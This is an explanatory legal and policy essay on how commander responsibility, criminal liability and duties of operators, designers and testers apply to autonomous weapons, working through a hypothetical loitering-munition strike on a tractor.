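# Commander responsibility and scalable human control over autonomous military systems

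## The principle and the background it needs

Commander responsibility is the principle that a military commander answers, legally, professionally or morally, for the people and machines under their command. Armies have long applied it to soldiers and ordinary weapons. Autonomous systems are machines that perform some functions without human intervention once a person has activated them. The principle is harder to apply to these systems because the commander who releases one may not know exactly what it will do or when. The difficulty is greatest with weapons. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated a call they had first made in 2023 for specific bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that the risks had intensified since then, according to Al-Monitor's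 *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

In October 2014, the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a collaborative programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union, made an early attempt to state the principle for autonomous systems. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future capabilities, led the project. Seven countries contributed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The Netherlands joined as an observer but did a substantial share of the work. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) turned the project's studies of definitions, law, ethics, operations and technology into guidance for senior people in defence ministries, industry and universities. The guidance is a non-binding recommendation for nations and international organisations to consider, and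 does not necessarily reflect the official view of any of them.

Kuptel and Williams close with a short list of principles that they say will stay constant as autonomy spreads, and the first is "Commander responsibility". "Commanders will remain responsible for the actions of personnel and machines under their command," they wrote, and operators or designers are "similarly responsible in certain cases". They expected this to act as a "natural limit" on how far autonomous functioning can reach. They advised policymakers and developers to always ensure "an option of scalable level of human control and auditability", depending on the military context and the level of risk. The commander here is the person with authority over a unit who decides whether, where and within what limits it uses a system. The operator activates the system, supervises it or can stop it. A designer is anyone who specifies,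 programs, trains or builds it.

Those few lines contain three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

Kuptel and Williams phrase the claim that responsibility stays with people as a forecast, but it is a claim about norms. Governments later stated much the same thing as an obligation. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems "must be retained" (CNAS, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, 2021).

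The claim that responsibility limits autonomy is a prediction about behaviour. Presumably, commanders who will have to answer for a machine's strikes decline to release one they cannot predict, and officials stop buying machines that commanders decline to use. Kuptel and Williams do not spell this out. They come closest in the next principle on their list, where they expect the use of autonomous systems to depend strongly on acceptable risk to the mission and on the risk of breaking the law. The prediction can fail even where the law is clear, because commanders who expect no investigation, or who stand to gain a great deal from speed, may release the machine anyway.

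The remaining claim is advice about design. Scalable human control means that people can adjust their degree of control to suit the situation, and auditability means that the system leaves records that let others reconstruct what the machine and the people did, and why. Elsewhere in the guidance, Kuptel and Williams list five factors for setting the level of control, and suggest that states build in auditing and data retention to help show that they have complied with the law. Because the advice uses the word "option", a system can satisfy it by having a setting for close human control, even if the unit that owns the system never uses that setting.

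### What makes a function autonomous

Kuptel and Williams distinguish between automatic and autonomous functions, both of which run without a person. An automatic function has a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs, so its behaviour is deterministic and largely predictable. An autonomous function's behaviour comes from the interaction between its programming and the environment, and may include adapting to events that nobody planned for. A thermostat is automatic, while a drone that loses its data link and works out a new route is navigating autonomously. The difference matters for responsibility because it affects what people can know in advance. *Autonomous Systems*, Williams and Scharre's 2015 follow-up volume to the guidance, reproduces a British Ministry of Defence definition under which the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable but its individual actions may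 not be.

Autonomy describes a machine's individual functions rather than the whole machine. A drone can fly itself while a person picks every target, and an uncrewed aircraft may still depend on a large crew on the ground. Kuptel and Williams disliked the phrase "autonomous system" for this reason, and compared it to calling a machine "radio-enabled" when practically every machine carries a radio. They conceded that the phrase was too common to abandon. It does little harm as long as one asks which functions are autonomous.

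The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has chosen. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon and explains how such weapons work. Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The person who activated the weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know the precise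 time or place of the strike.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and the American categories depend on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although a pressure fuse is about as automatic, in Kuptel and Williams's sense, as a device can be. A decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon, however much artificial intelligence it contains, because it recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the decision. The American wording is also less settled than it was, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the governing directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

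### How an attack passes from planning to engagement

An attack starts long before anyone launches a weapon. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal researcher, describes NATO's procedure in a chapter of Williams and Scharre. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, approves broad sets of targets and passes goals to a joint force commander. A cycle of six phases follows:

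1. Staff translate the commander's goals into desired effects and concrete tasks.
2. They develop particular targets, check them against international law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may use force), and rank them.
3. They analyse which weapons or other means could produce the effect, and discard any that cannot meet the legal and operational requirements.
4. The commander assigns a capability to the target, along with any restrictions.
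5. The assigned unit repeats the earlier steps in finer detail and carries out the mission.
6. Staff assess the results and adjust the goals.

In practice the phases overlap, and the staff has not always identified a particular target beforehand. In deliberate targeting, the staff already knows enough about the target to schedule an attack or hold one ready, while in dynamic targeting, the target turns up during operations and the staff must gather more information before acting.

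The fifth phase includes what Roorda calls the point of no return, after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, it comes when he or she pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that the crew can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on its own, it comes when someone launches the machine, perhaps well before any tank appears. Whoever decides to pass this point has to judge the current situation, how the weapon will function, and how the situation might change before the weapon strikes.

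Roorda concludes from this that the law requires the effects of people's decisions to comply with the rules, and does not require a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself. A crude machine might therefore be lawful in an empty stretch of sea and unlawful in a town, and planners can make up for a machine's limits by shrinking the area, shortening the mission or choosing a different weapon. The argument is sound, but it relies heavily on what one person knows at the point of no return. With an autonomous weapon, that person is deciding about strikes whose targets and timing are still unknown.

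### The rules that govern the attack

These rules belong to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and which soldiers often call the law of armed conflict. Three of them matter most in this field, and the definitions below follow the ICRC's.

**Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front qualifies by its use, but only while that use lasts. People can lose or regain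 protection even faster. For example, a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target.

**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits launching an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An attack is judged by what could reasonably have been foreseen when the decision was made, even if the actual harm turns out to be greater or less.

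**Precautions** are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or halt an attack once it is clear that the target is not lawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including both military and humanitarian considerations. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, which Roorda quotes in Williams and Scharre, such decisions are not to be judged in hindsight, but recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are not excused.

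Unlike someone aiming a rifle at a target in front of them, the user of an autonomous weapon has to apply these rules to targets that nobody has yet identified. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. It considers this feasible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. States disagree about which of those limits existing law already imposes.

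### Kinds of responsibility

When an attack goes wrong, more than one actor may be responsible for the same conduct, and under more than one body of rules (Boutin, 2021, *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

State responsibility arises when conduct attributable to a state breaches its international obligations, even if the breach causes no damage. It can arise before anyone uses a weapon, for instance if a state develops or buys one without checking that the weapon can be used lawfully.

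Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or awareness of the consequences. One form is command responsibility, under which a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Commander responsibility, the subject of the 2014 principle, has a confusingly similar name but is much broader.

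Members of the armed forces bear disciplinary responsibility to their service. The service can discipline them for breaching orders, safety rules or rules of engagement, even if the breach is not a crime. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets one such standard by requiring those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care".

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, regardless of what a court or disciplinary board decides. Kuptel and Williams argue that machines cannot bear it because they lack the kind of free will that would let anyone hold them responsible. They want policy to set out clearly how responsibility for unintended harm falls on the designer, the commander and the operator, but they think existing international law is adequate for state and criminal responsibility.

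### An invented case

Suppose a battalion commander releases ten loitering munitions, drones that circle and then strike, against armoured vehicles in an area of 4 square kilometres for 30 minutes. One operator can cancel attacks. One of the munitions kills a civilian driving a tractor.

If the munitions select and strike targets without waiting for the operator's approval, they are autonomous weapons under the American definition, even though the operator can cancel a strike. Such weapons may already be in use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

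Some of the commander's choices look prudent. Armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only against targets of that kind. The mission is also limited in space and time. But the ICRC would confine such weapons to places where no civilians are present, and at least one civilian was present here.

The driver's death does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law, since the rules concern what people could expect and what they could feasibly do. In a very similar example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The ICRC also holds, while acknowledging that others disagree, that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation. On that view, the attack on the tractor began when the commander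 released the munition. By Roorda's test, the point of no return came later, at the last moment when a command from the operator could still have stopped the strike. The facts do not establish whether the commander knew of farm traffic in the area, how well the munition's software could distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, or whether the operator saw the tractor in time.

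## Establishing what a commander answers for in law

A prosecutor who wanted to convict the battalion commander in the tractor case would have two main routes. One is direct liability, for carrying out or ordering an unlawful attack. The other is command responsibility, for the crimes of subordinates. Lawyers developed both for crimes that people commit, and neither fits easily when a machine makes the mistake.

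### Direct liability for an unlawful attack

The definitions of war crimes come mainly from two treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, lists "grave breaches" that states must prosecute. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and lists the crimes that the court can try. Both cover attacks on civilians and attacks that cause excessive civilian harm. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) sets out how they differ. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone, while under the Rome Statute, directing the attack at civilians is enough. The Rome Statute has the stricter test for disproportionate attacks, because the civilian harm must be "clearly" excessive.

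A lot of unlawful conduct falls outside both lists. Failing to take precautions, such as by not verifying a target, breaches international humanitarian law but is not in itself a war crime, though a court may treat it as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians. Neither treaty defines a specific crime of failing to aim at a particular military objective. This matters for the tractor case because the ICRC would most naturally call the attack "indiscriminate". A prosecutor would have to go further and show that the commander directed an attack at civilians, with the state of mind that the treaty requires.

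That state of mind is the mental element, or *mens rea*. The table shows how the usual degrees of *mens rea* apply to a commander who releases munitions against armoured vehicles in farmland.

| State of mind | The commander's position at release | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the munitions to strike civilians | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Indirect intent | Wants to destroy armour, but is virtually certain that the munitions will also attack tractors | Sufficient | Sufficient |
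| Recklessness | Sees a real risk that they will attack tractors, and takes it without justification | Sufficient on the prevailing reading | Probably insufficient |
| Negligence | Does not see the risk, although a careful commander would have | Insufficient | Insufficient |

The Protocol uses the word "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary interprets this to include recklessness, which means accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. International tribunals have agreed, though some scholars still dispute this. The Rome Statute's general rule requires "intent and knowledge". In 2014 the ICC's Appeals Chamber interpreted this as virtual certainty about future events, as Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough at the ICC. Others think the court could accept *dolus eventualis*,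 a related civil-law concept that covers someone who foresees a forbidden result and is reconciled to it.

Machine errors tend to fall in the part of the table where the treaties differ. A sniper who mistakes a farmer for a soldier and fires has still chosen that person. The commander in the hypothetical case has chosen a type of target and left the software to find examples of it. If the software takes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, nobody intended to strike the tractor, so the prosecution has to rely on how much risk the commander saw at release. A national court that applies the Protocol's standard could therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

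Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that intent, knowledge and recklessness are all harder to prove when a machine behaves in ways nobody expected. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and that nobody can lawfully use a system they do not reliably understand in the setting at hand. This argument places the fault in the decision to release the weapon rather than in the strike. But it does not supply the missing mental element, because releasing a poorly understood weapon in the hope that it will work is usually reckless at most.

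Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks critics overstate the difficulty, because people make targeting mistakes as well. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter has not committed a war crime either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, attributes the difficulty to people's reduced control over autonomous weapons during targeting. Heller's comparison seems fair for a single honest error. It is weaker for a commander who can foresee a steady rate of errors without knowing which munition will make them. If each engagement has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, the chance of at least one such strike in 300 independent engagements is about 95 per cent. Neither treaty settles whether a court may combine risks like this to find that a commander was virtually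 certain of the result.

Experts also disagree about what the commander has to know. Some whom Bo and colleagues cite want users to understand how the weapon works internally, while others think users need only understand its likely effects in the particular attack. The second view is easier to apply in a large organisation because nobody in an army can check everything. Bo and colleagues accept that users may assume that developers and testers did their work in good faith. If a weapon has had a proper legal review and its manual reflects that review, users can learn from the manual where and how they may lawfully use the weapon. Using it outside those conditions is then evidence of what the commander knew or intended.

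National law can go further than the treaties. Some states criminalise certain war crimes even when people commit them negligently, while others treat such negligence as a disciplinary or administrative matter. In the United States, ordinary offences that cover negligent killing or injury could apply to some conduct in war. American military law defines simple negligence as the absence of the care a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. Combatants are normally immune from domestic prosecution for acts of war, but only if those acts comply with international humanitarian law.

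### Command responsibility

The second route does not require the commander to have wanted, ordered or joined in the crime. Justice in Conflict traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, where they committed widespread atrocities. A US military commission in Manila convicted him of failing to control his troops, without requiring proof that he had ordered the killings. Critics have argued ever since that the prosecution never proved he knew of them.

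Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I put the principle into a treaty. Article 87 obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior of "penal or disciplinary" responsibility if the superior knew of it, or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is narrower in purpose and sets the conditions for a criminal conviction at the ICC: a superior-subordinate relationship, actual or imputed knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures against them.

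The superior-subordinate relationship depends on effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Formal rank creates only a presumption of it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test in the Čelebići case, which concerned the abuse of detainees in a Bosnian prison camp. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more prominent figure in the region, because the prosecution had not proved that he had authority over the camp.

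ICC judges later drew up a longer list of signs of control for the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. They considered whether a commander could issue orders and get troops to follow them, discipline or replace members of the force, send units into combat and withdraw them, and control weapons and money. They also considered whether he represented the movement's ideology. Ignored orders or a barely functioning chain of command suggest that a commander lacks control.

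The standard of knowledge depends on the court. At the Yugoslav tribunal, a superior "had reason to know" if he had some general information that put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. The Čelebići appeal judges refused to convict superiors merely because they had neglected to look for information. For military commanders, Article 28 instead says "should have known". ICC judges at the pre-trial stage of the Bemba case read this as imposing an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing, even without a warning. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, conclude that Article 28 sets a negligence standard. It is therefore much easier to meet than the intent and knowledge that the same treaty requires for a direct attack on civilians.

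A commander with control and knowledge must then do what is necessary and reasonable. This includes training troops in the law, obtaining reports on their conduct, issuing specific orders against crimes and, if necessary, postponing operations. After a crime, the commander must repress it or refer it to the authorities who can investigate and prosecute. Courts do not expect commanders to do what is impossible in their circumstances. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but in 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two, mainly because it found that they had misjudged what measures were open to him. Among other errors, they had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding distant troops in another country. Distance would also matter for a commander supervising a machine over an unreliable data link, although that commander, unlike Bemba, may have chosen to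 rely on the link.

Judges also disagree about what a convicted superior is guilty of. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, and requires that the crimes occur "as a result of" the failure to exercise proper control. The Yugoslav tribunal rejected any such causal requirement. In its 2005 *Halilović* judgment, it held that commanders are guilty of their own failure to act, with their responsibility weighed in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' offences. In Bemba's case, some ICC judges would have required a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if he had done his duty, while others saw no need for a causal link. Much of the argument about autonomous systems depends on this question.

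### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that command responsibility can apply directly between a commander and an autonomous weapon. They write about software that attacks computer networks, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a loitering munition. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates because they act within an organised system of command and control, and an autonomous weapon acts within the same system. A commander can give it instructions, restrict its targets, monitor it, replace it or withdraw it, so most of the signs of control in the Bemba judgment have some equivalent.

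They think effective control depends on the autonomous weapon and how it is used. Control is strong when the weapon attacks a short list of targets for a limited time and the commander can watch and stop it. It becomes doubtful when the weapon acts in fractions of a second, sends back more data than anyone can read, or enters a closed network, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it damaged Iranian centrifuges. If a weapon pursued a goal entirely outside its commander's framework, command responsibility could not arise.

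The harder step is to show that the machine committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine might meet the legal definition of knowledge, since it can register a circumstance and predict what its action will do. But they prefer to argue that the prohibited act alone is enough. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, the soldier may be blameless, but the commander who failed to stop the killing is still answerable. They would treat the machine in the same way. They rely on the Yugoslav tribunal's view that the commander's offence is a failure of duty, so the subordinate's guilt matters less than the harm the commander should have prevented.

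Spadaro rejects both steps. Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and courts have understood the relationship as one between people. Being able to withdraw or replace something does not make it a subordinate, because commanders can do that with every weapon. Training relies on soldiers having common sense and some basic morality, and the threat of punishment works on people. A commander cannot discipline a munition or hand it over to a prosecutor. If effective control means the ability to carry out these duties, a commander does not have it over a munition, however closely someone watches the munition.

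Spadaro holds that a commander answers for a subordinate's crime only if the subordinate committed it with all its elements, including the mental one. A machine is not comparable to a soldier excused by illness, because such an excuse is exceptional for a person, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. The argument also has an uncomfortable consequence for human subordinates. If the weapon's autonomy means that its operator lacked the necessary intent or knowledge, the operator committed no crime and the superior has none to answer for.

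Spadaro's argument about punishment is the weaker one. Article 28 refers to repressing crimes, and the Bemba trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. Buchan and Tsagourias can reply that a commander represses a machine's violations by correcting its software or taking it out of service. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) offers another answer, which is that courts should treat artificial intelligence as a "digital subordinate" for training and supervision, while discipline falls on the people behind it. But the paper's main examples are decision-support systems, where the chain of command already includes a human subordinate who accepted the machine's recommendation, so it is not obvious what treating the system as a subordinate adds.

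They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort. Buchan and Tsagourias are far more cautious, arguing that even strong influence over how a weapon behaves is not effective control and that a programmer would share command only in very exceptional circumstances.

Spadaro has the better case under current law. The treaty language concerns people, and a criminal court should be slow to stretch it against a defendant. Treating machines as subordinates would also make a commander's liability depend on how the law classifies the weapon, even when the commander is no more at fault. A commander who carelessly shells a farm with ordinary artillery has not committed a war crime under the Rome Statute, because negligence is not enough for direct liability. If the same commander, with the same degree of care, sends an autonomous munition that hits the farm,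 and the munition counts as a subordinate, the "should have known" standard applies and the commander may be a war criminal. Perhaps autonomous weapons deserve a stricter rule because they are harder to predict, but that is an argument for new legislation.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes command responsibility as scarcely applicable to weapons that operate independently, since the doctrine presupposes control over subordinates. Yet it recommends the doctrine as a key mechanism for cases in which a commander deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects. In such cases, the commander seems culpable for the decision to deploy, which is the commander's own act. Direct liability is therefore the more natural description, provided that the law accepts the commander's state of mind as sufficient.

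Command responsibility still applies when people use autonomous weapons to commit crimes. If an operator deliberately sends a munition after civilians, the operator's superior is in the same position as the superior of any other soldier. Spadaro also uses the doctrine to work out what superiors should do beforehand. They should make sure that operators understand how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. They should also limit where and for how long operators use it, and obtain reports on its attacks. A first malfunction may not be a crime by anyone, but it puts both operator and superior on notice, and the superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed.

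### Adapting the doctrine or looking beyond it

Those who want command responsibility to cover machine errors could change the law openly. Spadaro cites a 2017 chapter by Peter Margulies as one proposal to extend command responsibility to some violations by machines. She also cites him for the more modest point that commanders must understand the technology well enough to judge whether their forces can use it lawfully. States could extend command responsibility by amending the Rome Statute or concluding a new treaty. They could also rewrite their army manuals and military penal codes, which might gradually alter customary law.

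Spadaro doubts that the change is necessary or useful, arguing that it would introduce criminal negligence and make whoever was nominally in control liable every time, violating the principle of no punishment without fault. This objection is strongest if the commander would be convicted of the war crime itself. It is weaker against a separate, lesser offence of negligently releasing a weapon, with a lighter penalty. Legislators could define such an offence without treating the weapon as a soldier.

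James Kraska, who writes on the law of armed conflict, starts from military practice instead. His 2021 account of "command accountability" covers administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. Spadaro describes this as an attempt to reflect how armed forces work. Commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors for everything their unit does, including its choice of weapons and tactics. A superior who has lost confidence in a commander can reprimand or remove them without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. Kraska therefore denies that autonomous weapons create any accountability gap. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly considers administrative accountability an important and overlooked part of the debate.

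Kraska's position is the closest of these to the 2014 principle, which did not limit responsibility to crimes, and it avoids the question of whether a munition can be a subordinate. But he closes the gap partly by defining accountability more broadly. A letter of reprimand holds a commander to account in one sense, but the family of a dead tractor driver might reasonably think they have seen no justice. The sanction also depends on the commander's own superiors, who may have approved the weapon or wanted the attack.

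### The tractor case under three sets of facts

If the attack took place in a war between states, if both treaties apply, and if the operator served under the battalion commander, the outcome depends largely on what the commander knew.

Suppose the commander released the munitions after a patrol had reported farmers at work in the area that morning. The commander then knew that civilians were present, but not necessarily that the weapon would attack them. If the commander also knew that the software mistook tractors for armoured vehicles so often that a strike on one was virtually certain, the commander could be convicted under both treaties. If the commander knew only that such confusion was a real possibility, that would be recklessness, which is probably enough for a conviction under the Protocol but probably not at the ICC. If the commander had good grounds to think that the munitions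 could distinguish tractors from armoured vehicles, the patrol's report proves little by itself, because the law does not forbid every attack near civilians.

Command responsibility would depend on what the operator saw and did. An operator who deliberately let the strike go ahead with the tractor clearly visible on the screen may have committed a war crime by omission, though even that is uncertain. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but Bo and colleagues report that the Rome Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule about omissions. The commander would be liable only if he or she also knew, or should have known, that the operator would behave this way, and failed to prevent or punish it. If the operator never saw the tractor, then on Spadaro's reading no subordinate committed a crime and the charge against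 the commander fails. Buchan and Tsagourias would instead count the munition's strike as the underlying act and ask whether the commander had the power to prevent it.

**The commander never asked about farm traffic**, and nobody else checked, although a single call to the patrol would have revealed it. This is negligence, which is not enough for direct liability under either treaty. The exception would be a commander who suspected that farmers were there and avoided confirming it, which a court could treat as recklessness.

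The verdict here could depend on whether the munition counts as a subordinate. If it does, Article 28 applies, and a reasonable commander should have asked about civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias add that commanders cannot excuse themselves by pleading ignorance of technology. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, the same commander would probably be acquitted even if the munition were a subordinate, because no information had put the commander on notice. A criminal conviction therefore requires the court to accept both a contested view of machines and the test of knowledge that is stricter on commanders. Failing to ask about civilians is still a plain lapse of care and probably a breach of the duty to take precautions. Kraska's broader accountability is most useful here, because disciplinary action doesn't require the court to accept either point.

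Suppose a commander released munitions over farmland, relying on a test report that recorded no confusion between farm vehicles and armour in 2,000 trials. The report omitted that every trial had taken place in open desert. Scharf and Bazzy describe reliance on faulty machine-generated intelligence as a question of reasonable mistake of fact, and the same reasoning applies to a faulty test report. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the required mental element. An honest belief that the munitions would ignore tractors negates that element, and the reasonableness of the belief matters mainly as evidence that it was honest.

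Reasonableness matters more for command responsibility, because Article 28 has a negligence standard. Even if the munition were a subordinate, Buchan and Tsagourias would acquit a commander who sought the relevant information and assessed it reasonably. They would be less forgiving if the report had disclosed the desert range, because they think a reasonable commander does not send a weapon into an untested environment. If the omission was deliberate or careless, attention shifts to those who tested and approved the weapon. Such cases help explain why Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that artificial intelligence will force a change in the current theory of command responsibility.

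The commander's excuse might not hold for the whole 30-minute mission. Once the operator reports that a munition has hit a tractor, the commander knows that the test report was wrong about something important. Other munitions may still be circling, and the operator can cancel their attacks. If the commander lets them continue and another farmer dies ten minutes later, the test data will be a much weaker defence.

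## Dividing responsibility among operators, designers and the state

The battalion commander does not command the people who produced the misleading test report. By the time an autonomous weapon reaches a unit, engineers have trained its software, testers have measured its errors, lawyers have reviewed it and officials have bought it. Any of them may know something that would have changed the commander's decision. Bo and colleagues distinguish between prescribing responsibility, which sets out what each person must do to comply with the law, and ascribing it, which settles who answers for what has already happened. UN discussions have mostly concerned prescription, but have not settled who must do what, or when. This also hinders ascription, because a court can hardly find that a tester failed in a duty that nobody gave to testers.

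### Assigning duties before deployment

In 2019, states agreed on principles that apply human responsibility "across the entire life cycle" of a weapon and call for a responsible chain of human command and control. Bo and colleagues observe that it is still unclear what such a chain looks like for autonomous weapons. They want states to specify the intent, knowledge, behaviour and care that the law requires of each person involved.

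The table shows one possible division of responsibility. The duties to disclose are proposals, though some already appear in contracts or service rules. The last column describes the usual position under existing law, which varies by country.

| Role | What they control | What they must disclose | When they could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Activation, supervision and cancellation, as far as time and the data link allow | Malfunctions, unexpected strikes, a lost link, civilians in the area | Criminally, for knowingly using the weapon against civilians; under service discipline, for careless supervision |
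| Designer | Training data, target profiles, default settings, the means of stopping the weapon | Known failures, conditions missing from the training data, objects the software confuses | Criminally, for deliberately building in an unlawful effect or knowingly assisting a crime; in civil law, for defects, unless immunity applies |
| Tester | The choice of trials, the measure of error, the report | Where the trials took place, what they left out, how uncertain the results are | Criminally, in rare cases, for falsifying results to assist a crime; otherwise under employment, contract or service rules |
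| Legal reviewer | The legal opinion and any conditions on use | The evidence behind the opinion and the uses it does not cover | Usually only professionally; the state answers for a missing or inadequate review |
| Procurement authority | Requirements, contract terms, acceptance of the product and its updates | Limits stated by the supplier, requirements it waived, changes since approval | Administratively for carelessness; criminally for fraud or for knowingly assisting a crime |

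A tester's duty to disclose includes the limits of the test results. If a munition never mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in 2,000 independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 300 encounters with tractors is about 36 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the place where the unit will fight, which was not true of the desert trials.

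Disclosure also shifts responsibility from the designer to the commander. If a designer reports that the software confuses tractors with troop carriers, and a commander reads the report but releases the munitions near farms anyway, the designer has a better defence and the commander a worse one. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to warn about everything. Listing 200 possible failures in a manual protects the supplier but doesn't help a commander work out which ones matter for a particular operation. Suppliers should have a duty to inform the person who takes the decision, in terms that person can use. The procurement authority is best placed to insist on this because it writes the contract.

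### The obstacles to charging designers

According to Bo and colleagues, someone who develops an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people could be criminally responsible. Such engineers are presumably rare. More often, an engineer has made a mistake or has released software with a known weakness, hoping it will not matter.

Timing is one obstacle to prosecuting an engineer, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and the engineer may finish a target-recognition model years before the conflict begins. A prosecutor can answer that the crime took place when the weapon struck and that the engineer contributed to it in advance. But this makes the engineer an accomplice, and the Rome Statute requires anyone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The Yugoslav tribunal required only knowledge that the help would assist the crime. An engineer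 who hopes that a defect will never cause harm lacks that purpose and probably that knowledge too.

Responsibility is harder to prove when many people contribute to a system. One company may label the images, another may train the model and a third may install it, and a military team may then set the confidence level at which the munition strikes. Suppose the labellers put tractors and troop carriers in one broad category, the installers assumed that someone would separate them later, and the testers tried the system only in desert conditions. Each decision could have been defensible at the time. Bo and colleagues warn that it may be hard to establish when and where someone breached a duty, or how breaches by different people combine. A criminal court cannot convict one person for the combined small failures of several.

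Civil claims do not require criminal intent, but in the United States contractors have strong defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known dangers. The first is awkward to apply to machine learning, because a government might specify how often the software must recognise a tank without specifying, or even understanding, how it does so. If the software fails, it is debatable whether officials approved the feature responsible.

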